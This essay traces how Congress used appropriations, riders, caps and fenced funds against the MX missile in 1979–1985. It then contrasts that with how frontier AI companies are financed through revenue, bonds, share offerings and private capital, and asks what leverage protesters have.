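# Congressional funding votes as a lever against nuclear weapons, and what protest can use against privately financed AI

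## How nuclear weapons were paid for and how frontier AI is paid for

Congress must approve the money the United States government spends on nuclear weapons. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, American anti-nuclear campaigners tried to stop particular weapons from being built by pressing members of Congress to refuse money for them. Their best-known target was the MX, a ten-warhead land-based missile that the government later renamed Peacekeeper. At one stage the Air Force planned for as many as 200 of these missiles, but it deployed 50.

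Some people now want to stop or slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them. Company revenue, shareholders and lenders provide most of the money for those models, and no legislature votes on it each year. Anyone who hopes to copy the anti-nuclear campaigns therefore has to ask what, if anything, could replace the funding vote. The contrast is real but incomplete, because protesters sometimes had no way to influence weapons funding, and AI companies take some public money and need many public permissions.

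### One dollar for a missile

In the early 1980s, money for the MX missile began as part of one line in the Air Force's budget request. The Defense Department and the White House budget office revised the request, and early in the year the president sent it to Congress for the fiscal year that began on October 1.

Congress then considered the missile's funding in two separate bills. The Armed Services Committees of the House and Senate wrote the authorization, a law that sets up or continues a program and recommends a spending level but supplies no money. To get the money, the Air Force also needed an appropriation, a law that lets the government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose, usually for one year. A different pair of committees wrote the appropriation. Both bills had to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, so every year an opponent of the missile could fight two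 bills in each chamber.

The Air Force could not get this money without Congress. The Constitution forbids the Treasury from paying out money without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials from signing contracts for money that Congress hasn't supplied. Once the appropriation was law, the budget office released the funds, the Air Force signed a contract with a manufacturer, and the Treasury paid the manufacturer as the work went ahead, covering costs such as wages and rocket casings.

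Funding was usually for one year, but the Pentagon had three years to place contracts with money for buying weapons, and the companies could take longer than that to deliver. A vote to refuse money therefore stopped the next batch of missiles but not those already on order. Each batch was a new purchase, so opponents who lost one year could try again the next. If Congress passed nothing at all, the program ran out of money.

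### Who made the warheads, and who made the missiles

The government largely built its own nuclear warheads, but it did not build the missiles and bombers that carried them.

The government owned the plants that made warheads and paid companies to run them. The Department of Energy was in charge of making warheads, and its money came from a different appropriation bill than the Pentagon's. The Army built one such plant, Y-12 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs, and in later decades its workers made uranium parts for warheads. Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran Y-12 from 1947 to 1984. The government owned the land, buildings, machines and uranium. It repaid Union Carbide's operating costs and added a management fee. Du Pont ran the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for warheads, for a fee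 of only one dollar on top of its costs.

If Congress had stopped the work at Y-12, Union Carbide would have lost little beyond its fee, because it had not invested much in the buildings. The Treasury would have been left with an idle plant and the bill for cleaning it up. The workers would have lost their jobs, and they knew it. In 1982 the magazine Southern Exposure described a local group that wanted to convert Y-12 to other uses but had not yet persuaded the workers or the town that it had other jobs to offer. In the same article, an editor at SANE, a disarmament organization, estimated that halting nuclear weapons production in 1983 might put more than 300,000 jobs at risk across the country. So members of Congress heard from many voters who could lose their jobs, even where no private owner would lose a plant.

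The Air Force, by contrast, bought the MX missile from private manufacturers, including Boeing, Martin Marietta and TRW, with Thiokol, Aerojet and Hercules supplying the rocket stages. Unlike the warhead plant, these were private businesses that had shareholders and hoped to make a profit. The two systems did overlap a little, since the Air Force owned some of the factories and tooling that its suppliers used, and Martin Marietta took over the running of Y-12 in 1984.

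The missile makers had only one customer, the United States government. American law forbids private persons to own nuclear weapons, and a company can't export a long-range missile without the government's consent. Even Britain bought the American missiles for its submarines through that government. If Congress declined to buy the MX, Boeing couldn't offer it to anyone else. Boeing could still sell airliners, and a supplier whose contract was canceled could claim its costs and some profit for work already done, but not the profit on missiles that the Air Force never ordered.

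Congress could therefore end a weapon with a funding vote even when privately owned companies made it, because Congress controlled the only lawful buyer. This matters for AI because people often treat private ownership as the only relevant difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear freeze

The largest movement of the period began with a proposal for an arms agreement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," which proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Both the proposal and the movement became known as the nuclear freeze. On June 12, 1982, supporters marched in New York City. An article in Southern Exposure, whose writers worked for a peace center in Memphis and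 supported the marchers, put the crowd at up to a million. By that September, according to the same article, 17 state legislatures, 446 town meetings, 276 city councils and 56 county councils had backed some version of the proposal. That autumn voters approved freeze referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. The House narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 and passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Republican majority in the Senate blocked it. The resolution asked for an agreement that a president had to negotiate and the Soviet Union had to sign, and it did not cut funding for any weapon. Congress could remove a weapon's funding from a spending bill without a treaty or Soviet consent.

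### Where the AI money comes from

Frontier AI companies are funded in several ways rather than through a single budget. The largest sums come from firms that were rich before frontier AI development began.

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earn large amounts from shopping, software, advertising and cloud computing. They put much of it into capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), mainly for data centers and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own reports and finds that they spent more than $210 billion this way in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For all of 2026, the four plan to spend $720–740 billion, including $220 billion by Amazon. These totals overstate their spending on AI because they include other assets, such as Amazon's warehouses. They also leave out other big builders, such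 as Oracle and SpaceX.

Each MX missile cost about $70 million, or roughly $206 million in 2025 money. At the 2025 figure, the 50 that the Air Force deployed cost about $10 billion, excluding development and warheads. At their third-quarter rate, the four companies spend that much in under five days.

Until recently the four companies could pay for nearly all of this investment out of current earnings. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) puts their investment in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion and the cash from their operations at $498 billion. In the same months of 2025 they had $144.3 billion left over after investment. Fitzgerald's count of investment for the nine months of 2026 is higher, over $515 billion, perhaps because he includes leased equipment. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more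 than they took in, by a combined $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Only Microsoft still took in more than it spent. All these quarterly figures come from company accounts that auditors don't normally certify until the end of the financial year.

So the companies borrow, partly by issuing bonds. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Other money comes from private credit, which is financing from investment firms outside the banks and the public bond market. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports, for instance, that SpaceX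 has made a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and server hardware.

Frontier AI companies also sell shares. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, held its first public share offering, the largest on record, on November 18, 2026. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that about $79.4 billion of the proceeds went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from investors including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Several of these investors also have contracts to supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so some of their money will probably come back to them as sales. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports from the prospectus that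 seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote, which leaves new shareholders with little say.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has put off its own stock market listing until 2027 and still raises money privately. In November it was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion and had closed an initial $11 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

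### What the customers pay

Customer revenue is the part of AI finance that grew fastest in 2026, and the published figures vary a lot in quality.

Anthropic's figures are the better ones because it had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It took in about $16.96 billion in the third quarter and $33.24 billion from January through September, according to its own interim figures, not audited annual accounts. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports that the filing also gave a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of $81 billion on October 31.

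OpenAI publishes no such accounts. The figure of $10 billion for its third-quarter revenue comes from one unnamed person cited by Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That figure is better supported, because OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the company had ended September at close to $50 billion. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated in the early autumn. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, writes that OpenAI's number has since come down to $50 billion, partly because of accounting treatment. Blake's site is a minor one and the explanation could be wrong, but the lower figure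 fits what Friar said.

Annualized revenue is a projection, not a record of a year's sales. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, which assumes that customers will keep spending at the current pace. Bloomberg adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically counted revenue differently, so the exact gap between their figures means little.

Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 also overstates its reliance on investors' money. According to Kahawatungu's breakdown of the filing, $72.4 billion of that loss came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could turn into shares. When the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Anthropic made $974 million on ordinary operations in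 the second quarter. It lost $567 million in the third, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

OpenAI, by contrast, had a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to a figure PYMNTS relays, again from an unnamed source. If that and the $10 billion of revenue are both right, customers covered a little under half of OpenAI's operating costs, and the company has to fund much of the rest with capital it has raised. It told the Journal that it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic held a similar sum, $131 billion, before the share offering.

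Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they have. The Journal puts OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. For Anthropic, Kahawatungu counts about $637 billion in contracts with named suppliers, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. To keep these promises, the companies need years of growing sales or a great deal of new capital, probably both.

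### Where the two systems differ

A missile maker had one lawful customer, the federal government. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI told its investors ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, and Kahawatungu reports that more than 11,900 customers each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Federal agencies also buy AI, and tax breaks add some public money, but Congress can't end frontier AI by declining to buy it.

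Investors often refuse money to AI companies. OpenAI recently cut the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation, according to the Journal, and its annualized revenue at the end of November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook. But these refusals are hard for a protester to use because they happen at no set time or place. An MX opponent in Congress knew which bill carried the money and roughly when it would reach the floor, and a constituent knew whose office to call. Thousands of lenders, shareholders and customers make the equivalent decisions about AI, each for their own reasons, and when one refuses, the company can ask another. If legislators go home without voting, the results for the two kinds of funding are opposite, as the last row below shows.

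| | Nuclear warheads | Missiles and bombers such as the MX | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the plant? | The federal government, which pays a company to run it | Mostly private manufacturers | Private companies and their shareholders |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, through the Department of Energy | Taxpayers, through the Defense Department | Customers, shareholders, lenders and the large technology companies, with some public money |
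| Who buys? | The federal government | The federal government, whose consent any foreign sale would need | Businesses, consumers and government agencies |
| How often is approval needed? | Every year | Every year, for each new batch | On no fixed schedule; investors decide when a company asks for capital |
| What happens if nobody votes? | Work stops when the money runs out | No new orders; work already under contract continues | The business continues |

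## How withholding money differs from passing a ban

A weapons program stops if Congress doesn't vote to fund it, because the Constitution's Appropriations Clause provides that "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury" except under appropriations "made by Law." As the law professor Josh Chafetz told Congress in *Protecting Congress's Power of the Purse and the Rule of Law* (2020), the Treasury secretary can't pay out any money without pointing to an enacted law.

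The clause doesn't say how often Congress must vote. Another clause limits money for armies to two years, but government lawyers have long read that limit as covering the upkeep of troops and not the purchase of weapons. Congress votes on appropriations every year out of habit, which Chafetz traces to the first Congresses' wish to keep close control over spending. It can drop the habit for a particular agency. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a standing law that lets a consumer agency draw its money from the Federal Reserve without a new vote each year. Anti-nuclear campaigners had a funding vote to contest every year partly because Congress had never given the Air Force such an arrangement.

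### Why the Air Force couldn't spend first and ask later

In the nineteenth century, federal agencies got around the clause by spending their money early and then asking Congress for more, a practice lawyers call a coercive deficiency. Stiff (2020), in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, cites a congressman's 1843 complaint that Congress had given the Navy $1 million for certain purposes and the Navy secretary had hired enough workers to use up $2 million. Congress could refuse to pay the workers, but then it would take the blame.

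Congress responded with the Antideficiency Act, which it first passed in 1870 and later tightened. The act forbids federal employees to spend more than an appropriation provides or to sign contracts for money that Congress hasn't supplied. It also forbids them to accept free labor, except in emergencies, because some people who had worked without pay later asked Congress to pay them. An official who breaks the act can be fired. According to Chafetz, it is also the only law on federal spending that carries criminal penalties.

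If Boeing had offered in 1983 to build MX missiles on credit and wait for Congress to change its mind, no Air Force officer could lawfully have signed the contract.

### Deletions, riders, caps and fences

Congress voted on the MX missile in two yearly bills, an authorization and an appropriation, and only the appropriation supplied money. In July 1982, the House approved production of the missile in the authorization bill, and President Reagan said he was "most gratified" (Reagan Library, 1982). In December, the same House refused the money, so its July approval funded no missiles.

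The simplest way to refuse money is to delete it from the bill. On December 7, 1982, the House voted 245 to 176 for an amendment by Joseph Addabbo, a New York Democrat, that removed all $988 million for MX production (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751*). A week later it voted 217 to 196 to delete the money for the Clinch River breeder reactor, an experimental power plant in Tennessee, except the cost of shutting the project down (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 775*).

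Deleting one part of a program's funding leaves the rest in place. Addabbo's amendment, for example, deleted only the MX's production money. The bill the House passed also reduced the MX's research money, as Voteview notes, but the House still approved $2.5 billion for research and development, according to Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted*.

Deleting a project's money also may not stop the project, because Congress often appropriates one large sum for many projects. The law that settled defense spending that December, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-377* (1982), gives the Air Force $4.94 billion for missiles in a single paragraph that doesn't mention the MX. Stiff explains that an agency may generally move money between projects within one account unless a statute forbids it. Committees publish reports on how they expect agencies to divide the money, but those reports aren't legally binding.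 In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts couldn't review the Indian Health Service's decision to close a regional program for disabled children, even though the agency had repeatedly told Congress that the program was running. Agencies still have a reason to follow the reports, because they have to ask the same committees for money again the next year.

Opponents who want more certainty can add a funding rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids using the money for a named purpose or attaches a condition to it. A rider in the December 1982 law barred the CIA and the Defense Department from giving military help to groups trying to overthrow the government of Nicaragua. Stiff reports that the Justice Department and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, agree that officials violate the Antideficiency Act if they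 break a rider in the law that supplied their money. If the rider is in another law, the GAO thinks they still violate the act, but the Justice Department disagrees.

A cap allows a program but limits its size, in dollars or numbers. The December 1982 law limited how many American troops could be stationed on shore in Europe, and in 1985 Congress capped the deployed MX force at 50 missiles. A cap suits a legislature where neither side has the votes to get everything it wants.

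Fenced funds are the most interesting of these tools for a protester. Congress approves the money, but the agency can't spend it until a condition is met. Some conditions are small. The same law, for example, required the Navy to produce a proper cost estimate before spending $300 million on hospital ships.

The fence Congress put around the MX was much more elaborate. Until both chambers gave their approval in a further vote, the Air Force could not conduct the first flight test or begin full-scale engineering of a basing mode, meaning the way it would house and protect the missiles. The president first had to report on the alternatives, no earlier than March 1, 1983. If a committee did not act on the approval resolution within 45 days, the resolution went to the floor anyway. Debate could last at most 50 hours, and nobody could offer amendments.

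These rules helped the missile's supporters, because no committee could keep the resolution from a vote and no group of senators could filibuster it. But supporters had to win in both chambers. If either one voted no, or never voted, the money could not be spent.

Fences can increase the number of votes that supporters have to win. In 1985 supporters had to win four votes, two in each chamber, to release $1.5 billion for 21 MX missiles, so opponents could have blocked the money by winning any one of them. The House approved the third by 219 to 213 (Los Angeles Times, *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213*) and the last by 217 to 210 (Los Angeles Times, *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210*).

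The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* cast doubt on fences that rely on a resolution never sent to the president. The Court struck down a law that let a single chamber overturn deportation decisions, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The same reasoning probably applies to the 1982 MX fence, which relied on such a resolution. Congress can avoid the problem by requiring a joint resolution, which the president signs or vetoes like a bill.

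### When a default of zero helps, and when it doesn't

The "reversion point" is political scientists' term for what happens if a vote fails. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal used it in their work on school budget referendums in Oregon in the late 1970s. When Congress votes on money for new missiles, the reversion point is zero funding.

In their model, one side makes an offer that voters can only accept or reject. The voter in the middle compares the offer with the default and picks whichever is closer to what she wants. Suppose the middle member of the House wants 10 missiles this year and dislikes a surplus as much as an equal shortfall. If the default is zero, rejecting the bill leaves her 10 short, so she will accept any offer up to 20. If the default were 8, she would accept no more than 12. In general, if she wants *m* missiles and the default is a smaller number *d*, the most she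 will accept is 2*m* − *d*.

A default of zero clearly favors the opponents only when the middle member wants no missiles. If she wants some, that default lets the Pentagon get more than she would have chosen.

In 1982 the middle of the House seems to have wanted research on the MX missile but no production yet. Addabbo's amendment let members vote for exactly that, so they didn't face an all-or-nothing choice. Members usually face one later, when each chamber must accept or reject the final bill that the House and Senate have negotiated.

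Romer and Rosenthal's model has one decisive voter. *Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, asks who is decisive when a law needs several different majorities. If all 100 senators lined up from a bill's strongest supporter to its strongest opponent, and ending debate took 60 votes, the 60th senator would decide whether the bill could pass. If the president is going to veto the bill, it also needs the 67th senator and enough members of the House to override the veto. Existing policy survives whenever one of these pivotal legislators prefers it to the bill.

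Krehbiel used the model to explain why Congress so often changes nothing. The effect of that inaction depends on the default, which is no new missiles in one case and business as usual for AI companies in the other.

### What 245 votes can do

On December 7, 1982, 421 members voted on the MX missile in a House of 435 seats. Time reports that 50 Republicans opposed Reagan and 38 Democrats supported him.

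Suppose these 245 members want only to stop new MX production. The Senate can pass a bill that contains the money, and the president can demand it, but neither can appropriate it without the House. The 245 can keep the Air Force from signing a contract for new missiles without any senator's support, as long as they stay united and reject any bill that restores the money.

If the same 245 House members wanted to ban something private companies may lawfully do, such as building large data centers, which a proposed moratorium would pause, they could pass the ban in the House. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate unless 60 senators vote to end it, so 41 senators can usually block a bill. If the bill passed both chambers and the president vetoed it, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. With 421 House members voting, that is 281 votes, 36 more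 than the 245 supporters. If every member voted, it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

The same House voted 236 to 187 for a balanced budget amendment to the Constitution, which also needed a two-thirds majority. The Christian Science Monitor's *How House voted on the proposed balanced budget amendment* reports that the measure fell 46 votes short.

| | Refusing new money for a missile | Banning a lawful private activity |
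|---|---|---|
| House | A majority, such as 245 to 176 | A majority, such as 245 to 176 |
| Senate | No votes needed while the House holds out | Usually 60 votes to end debate, then a majority |
| President | No consent needed | A signature, or a veto override with 290 House and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes |
| If the chambers deadlock | No contracts for new missiles | The activity stays legal |
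| How long a success lasts | Usually until the next year's bill | Until Congress repeals the ban or it expires |

The last row favors the ban, because opponents of a missile must win a majority again every year. In November 1983 Addabbo tried to strike $2.2 billion for the MX and lost 208 to 217, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > House > Vote 409*. In the autumn of 1985 the House voted 211 to 208 to delete the money for a dozen missiles, then reversed itself 214 to 210 while working on the same bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects, OKs 12 MXs*. A ban is much harder to pass, but once it passes, deadlock protects it, because the companies would need 60 senators to undo it.

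### What happened to the House's deletion

In the simple model, the House votes no and production stops. The actual record of December 1982 is messier.

The House Appropriations Committee started from a draft that already funded the MX missile, so opponents needed a majority to take the money out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan plan for MX wins a House committee vote* reports that the vote tied, 26 to 26, and the money stayed in. Opponents then had to try again on the House floor.

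After opponents won in the House by 69 votes, Reagan turned to the Senate. On December 10 he told reporters that no decision facing senators was more critical than the vote on producing the missile, according to a transcript at the Reagan Library (1982). The two chambers then agreed on a text that contained no specific money for production but still funded research, with the fence around that money. When Reagan signed the law on December 21, he said he was disappointed but could still deploy the first missiles in 1986 once Congress approved a basing plan, according to a statement also held by the Reagan Library (1982). The opponents' win in the House had delayed production and led to another vote.

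The law that Reagan signed was a continuing resolution, which Congress passes to keep agencies funded when it hasn't finished its regular spending bills. According to the summary in Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 779*, where the two chambers had approved different amounts for an activity, the lesser amount or the more restrictive authority would apply. If that rule had covered the MX, the House's zero would have applied whatever sum the Senate chose, and either chamber could have cut off any program in the same way, without the other's agreement.

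But the text Congress enacted is much narrower. The rule in section 101(a) applies only to the bills listed there, and the only one listed is the bill for the Treasury, the Postal Service and general government. Defense money comes under section 101(c), which sets out a complete defense spending bill and gives it effect as if Congress had passed it in the normal way. So the House and Senate decided the MX question by bargaining rather than by formula.

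For other programs, the resolution made continued funding the default. The energy and water bill normally funded the Energy Department's warhead work. According to Voteview, the resolution continued the activities in that bill at their current rate, with a separate limit on atomic defense work. Projects that had received no money the year before needed the approval of the appropriations committees. The department also couldn't use the money for anything that would significantly reduce employment in its programs. Opponents of warhead production had no separate decision to contest, and the plants kept running. A continuing resolution like this one protects existing programs and delays new ones. MX production was new in 1982, which made it an easier target than warhead plants that had been operating for decades.

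The resolution also combined six of the year's 13 regular spending bills. On December 14 the House passed its version by 204 to 200, so two members could have defeated it by switching sides. A member who cared mainly about the MX was also voting on the running costs of Social Security and on six-day mail delivery. If the resolution failed, the Antideficiency Act would force the agencies that ran out of money to stop most of their work. This weakens the count of 245, because members who would vote to delete one missile may not be willing to close half the government over it.

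Reagan had the same problem. He disliked the treatment of the MX, the cuts to foreign aid, and the shortage of production money for the Pershing II, a missile intended for Europe, but he could only sign or veto the whole package. A veto was a poor threat from a president who wanted more defense spending than Congress would give him, because it would have removed the money for the rest of the armed forces along with the fence.

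### Presidents who don't follow the appropriation

Presidents can also resist through the Justice Department. If its lawyers decide that a rider is unconstitutional, the administration considers itself free to spend the money without obeying the rider. Chafetz compares this to vetoing the rider alone, a power the Constitution doesn't give the president. He suggests that Congress add a clause that takes the money away from any agency that rejects the rider.

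A president can also refuse to spend what Congress has approved. Richard Nixon did this so often that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974. Stiff explains that the act lets a president ask Congress to cancel funding, and lets him delay spending for certain practical reasons, but not because he dislikes the policy. Enforcement has been weak. The GAO can sue to release the money, but as of 2020 it had apparently done so only once, in 1975.

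A president can help a weapon's opponents by withholding money that Congress has approved for it. In 1992, for example, the GAO found that the defense secretary clearly didn't intend to carry out the program for the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors that Congress had funded. But withholding can't supply money for a weapon that Congress has refused to fund.

To pay for something Congress has refused to fund, a president has to take the money from somewhere else. Agencies may move money between accounts only if a law allows it. In 2019, after Congress provided much less than the president had asked for to build barriers on the Mexican border, the Trump administration moved Defense Department money to the project, relying on powers Congress had given the Pentagon in earlier laws. Members who want a refusal to hold therefore have to check whether laws Congress has already passed allow the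 money to be moved.

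## The campaign against the MX missile, 1979–1985

Opponents of the MX missile won a fight over the land it would occupy before they won any over its funding. In 1979 the Air Force was developing the missile but had nowhere safe to put it. Its existing land-based missiles, the Minutemen, stood in underground silos whose positions the Soviet Union knew. Many American strategists feared that accurate new Soviet warheads could destroy them before launch, a danger they called the "window of vulnerability." Putting the MX in the same silos would make each silo a more valuable target, because one or two Soviet warheads could then destroy ten American ones. Critics also argued that such a vulnerable missile would be useful mainly for striking first.

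President Carter's administration planned to hide 200 MX missiles in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. The Air Force would build 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile, and shuttle the missiles among them. To be sure of destroying all 200, the Soviet Union would have had to aim at every shelter.

### The land fight in Utah and Nevada

Michael Mawby, a lobbyist who joined the disarmament group SANE in late 1977, was one of the first people to organize against the plan. He recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Michael Mawby, 1987* (1987) that SANE had just finished a campaign against the B-1 bomber and was looking for a new issue. Its staff thought the MX was dangerous and expensive. It differed from other such weapons because the Air Force wanted to move it around in people's backyards.

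By Mawby's account, the system would have covered an area five times the size of Connecticut, restricted who could use the land, and drawn heavily on scarce water. The Air Force sent a general to reassure residents, who called his presentations a dog and pony show. It also had to rename the plan, originally called "multiple aim point," because people in Utah and Nevada didn't want to be aim points.

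In late 1979 Mawby spent three weeks in the two states. He found a few worried people in Reno, Las Vegas and the rural counties, and a stronger group in Salt Lake City around Frances Farley, a state senator. The Air Force later complained that outsiders had stirred up the protest. Mawby said he brought information and put people in touch with one another, and that SANE then deliberately stayed in the background. An outside peace group could hardly have created the most important opponents, which included the Mormon Church and associations of cattlemen, sheep ranchers and wheat growers. According to Mawby, two very conservative senators, Jake Garn of Utah and Paul Laxalt of Nevada, privately told the Reagan White House that it couldn't put the system in their states.

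Reagan dropped the shelters in 1981, but the missile's opponents in Congress could not have forced him to. In May 1980, during the land fight, the California Democrat Ronald Dellums asked the House to delete $1.55 billion for developing the missile and its basing system. He lost 82 to 319, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 884* (1980). The land fight drew support from people who would never have voted with Dellums, because a rancher or a conservative senator could want the country to have the missile and still refuse to have it nearby.

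But this kind of victory kept the missile out of one place without cancelling it. Reagan's administration still wanted the MX and spent the next year looking for somewhere else to put it. Mawby thought this helped his side, because people all over the country now had to wonder whether the missile would be based near them.

### Why Common Cause chose a fight over money

Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, joined the campaign in 1982 after its governing board debated at length whether to take up nuclear arms control. Fred Wertheimer was its president from 1981 to 1995, according to GBH Openvault's *Interview with Fred Wertheimer, 1987* (1987). In the interview, which appears as GBH Openvault's *MX Missile*, he gave several reasons for picking the MX.

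Common Cause campaigned against the MX partly because the case for the missile was weak. Its supporters had justified it as the solution to vulnerable silos, but they still had no safe place to put it. Congress also kept voting on the missile, which gave Common Cause's members something specific to ask for. Wertheimer also wanted to end the habit of leaving nuclear policy to a "nuclear priesthood" of experts. He believed that no administration that wanted a nuclear weapon had ever failed to get it, so stopping one would change how officials planned future ones.

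He also said that Common Cause was interested in the MX "because it was a fight over money." He believed that campaigners had to win votes on actual dollars to have any effect.

SANE first opposed the missile with the backyard argument. Mawby said its supporters learned to prioritize funding during the campaign, after the House passed a nuclear freeze resolution and then voted to fund the missile anyway.

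### How they lobbied

Dozens of organizations met every week in Washington to plan for the next vote. Wertheimer estimated that they involved tens of thousands of people around the country and faced seven or eight votes in two years. They lost most of these votes, but by small enough margins to justify trying again.

Members of Congress tended to defer to the Pentagon on nuclear strategy, so the coalition's lobbyists looked for people whose experience matched the Pentagon's. Mawby said that two former CIA directors, William Colby and Stansfield Turner, and a former defense secretary, Harold Brown, took part in some way. Some of the coalition's experts wrote about the missile, and some met with members in person. Brown's involvement is striking because he had run the Pentagon when it planned the shelters.

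Mawby thought that pressure in the home districts counted for more. He told a story about a congressman so tired of the MX that he told his staff to book no meetings about it during a recess. They booked one with farmers instead. A dozen came with a letter against the missile, signed by many of their neighbors, and spent most of the meeting debating nuclear strategy with him. Mawby didn't name the congressman, and lobbyists like to tell such stories, but the tactic is easy to understand, because a member can ignore a peace group more safely than a dozen farmers from his own district.

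The coalition also needed members who would offer its amendments. Wertheimer singled out three Democrats. Les AuCoin of Oregon sat on the subcommittee that wrote the defense appropriation, and Nicholas Mavroules of Massachusetts sat on the Armed Services Committee, so the campaign had an advocate working on each of the year's two bills. Barney Frank of Massachusetts sat on neither committee, but he was a quick and funny debater who made the missile's supporters look ridiculous on the House floor.

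### The votes

The table lists the main votes, using counts from roll-call records where they exist because other accounts are sometimes wrong. For example, the Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* gives the House vote of December 1982 as 276 to 145, but the record shows 245 to 176.

| Date | Who voted | Question | Yes–no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 1980 | House | Delete $1.55 billion for development? | 82–319 | Money stays |
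| December 1982 | House Appropriations Committee | Remove the production money? | 26–26 | Tie, so the money stays |
| December 7, 1982 | House | Delete $988 million for production? | 245–176 | Money deleted |
| May 24, 1983 | House | Release the fenced money for testing and basing? | 239–186 | Approved |
| May 25, 1983 | Senate | Release the same money? | 59–39 | Approved |
| July 20, 1983 | House | Strike production from the authorization? | 207–220 | Production stays |
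| July 26, 1983 | Senate | Bar money for deployment? | 42–57 | No bar |
| November 1, 1983 | House | Strike $2.2 billion from the appropriation? | 208–217 | Money stays |
| November 7, 1983 | Senate | Delete the MX money? | 37–56 | Money stays |
| May 16, 1984 | House | Suspend purchases for a year? | 212–218 | No suspension |
| June 14, 1984 | Senate | Set aside a proposal to delete 21 missiles? | 55–41 | Missiles stay |
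| June 14, 1984 | Senate | Set aside a proposal for a one-year delay? | 49–48 | No delay |
| March 1985 | Senate, twice | Release $1.5 billion for 21 more missiles? | 55–45 both times | Approved |
| March 26, 1985 | House | Release the same money, first vote? | 219–213 | Approved |
| March 28, 1985 | House | Release the same money, second vote? | 217–210 | Money released |
| May 21, 1985 | Senate | End production? | 42–56 | Production continues |
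| May 23, 1985 | Senate | Limit deployment to 50? | 78–20 | Limit adopted |
| June 18, 1985 | House | Declare that deployment should stop at 40? | 233–184 | Adopted |
| October 30, 1985 | House | Delete money for 12 more missiles? | 211–208, then 210–214 | Deleted, then restored |

After December 1982 the missile's opponents never again won a lasting House majority for refusing production money, and they never had one in the Senate, but they did win a limit on the missile.

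### Dense pack and the Scowcroft Commission

The opponents' big win in December 1982 owed a great deal to the administration's plan for basing the missile. Under the plan, known as "dense pack," the Air Force would put its MX silos very close together. The first Soviet warheads to explode were supposed to wreck the ones arriving just behind them, so that many of the American missiles would survive. This had some basis in physics, but members of Congress had to accept that bunching the missiles together made them safer. Wertheimer called the plan a laughingstock. He also conceded that both chambers had strong majorities for the MX at the time, which suggests that many of the 245 members were voting against the basing plan rather than the missile itself.

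Joseph Addabbo, who had led the fight in the House, told the Monitor that the vote was "a forerunner of things to come in the next Congress," but his prediction soon proved wrong.

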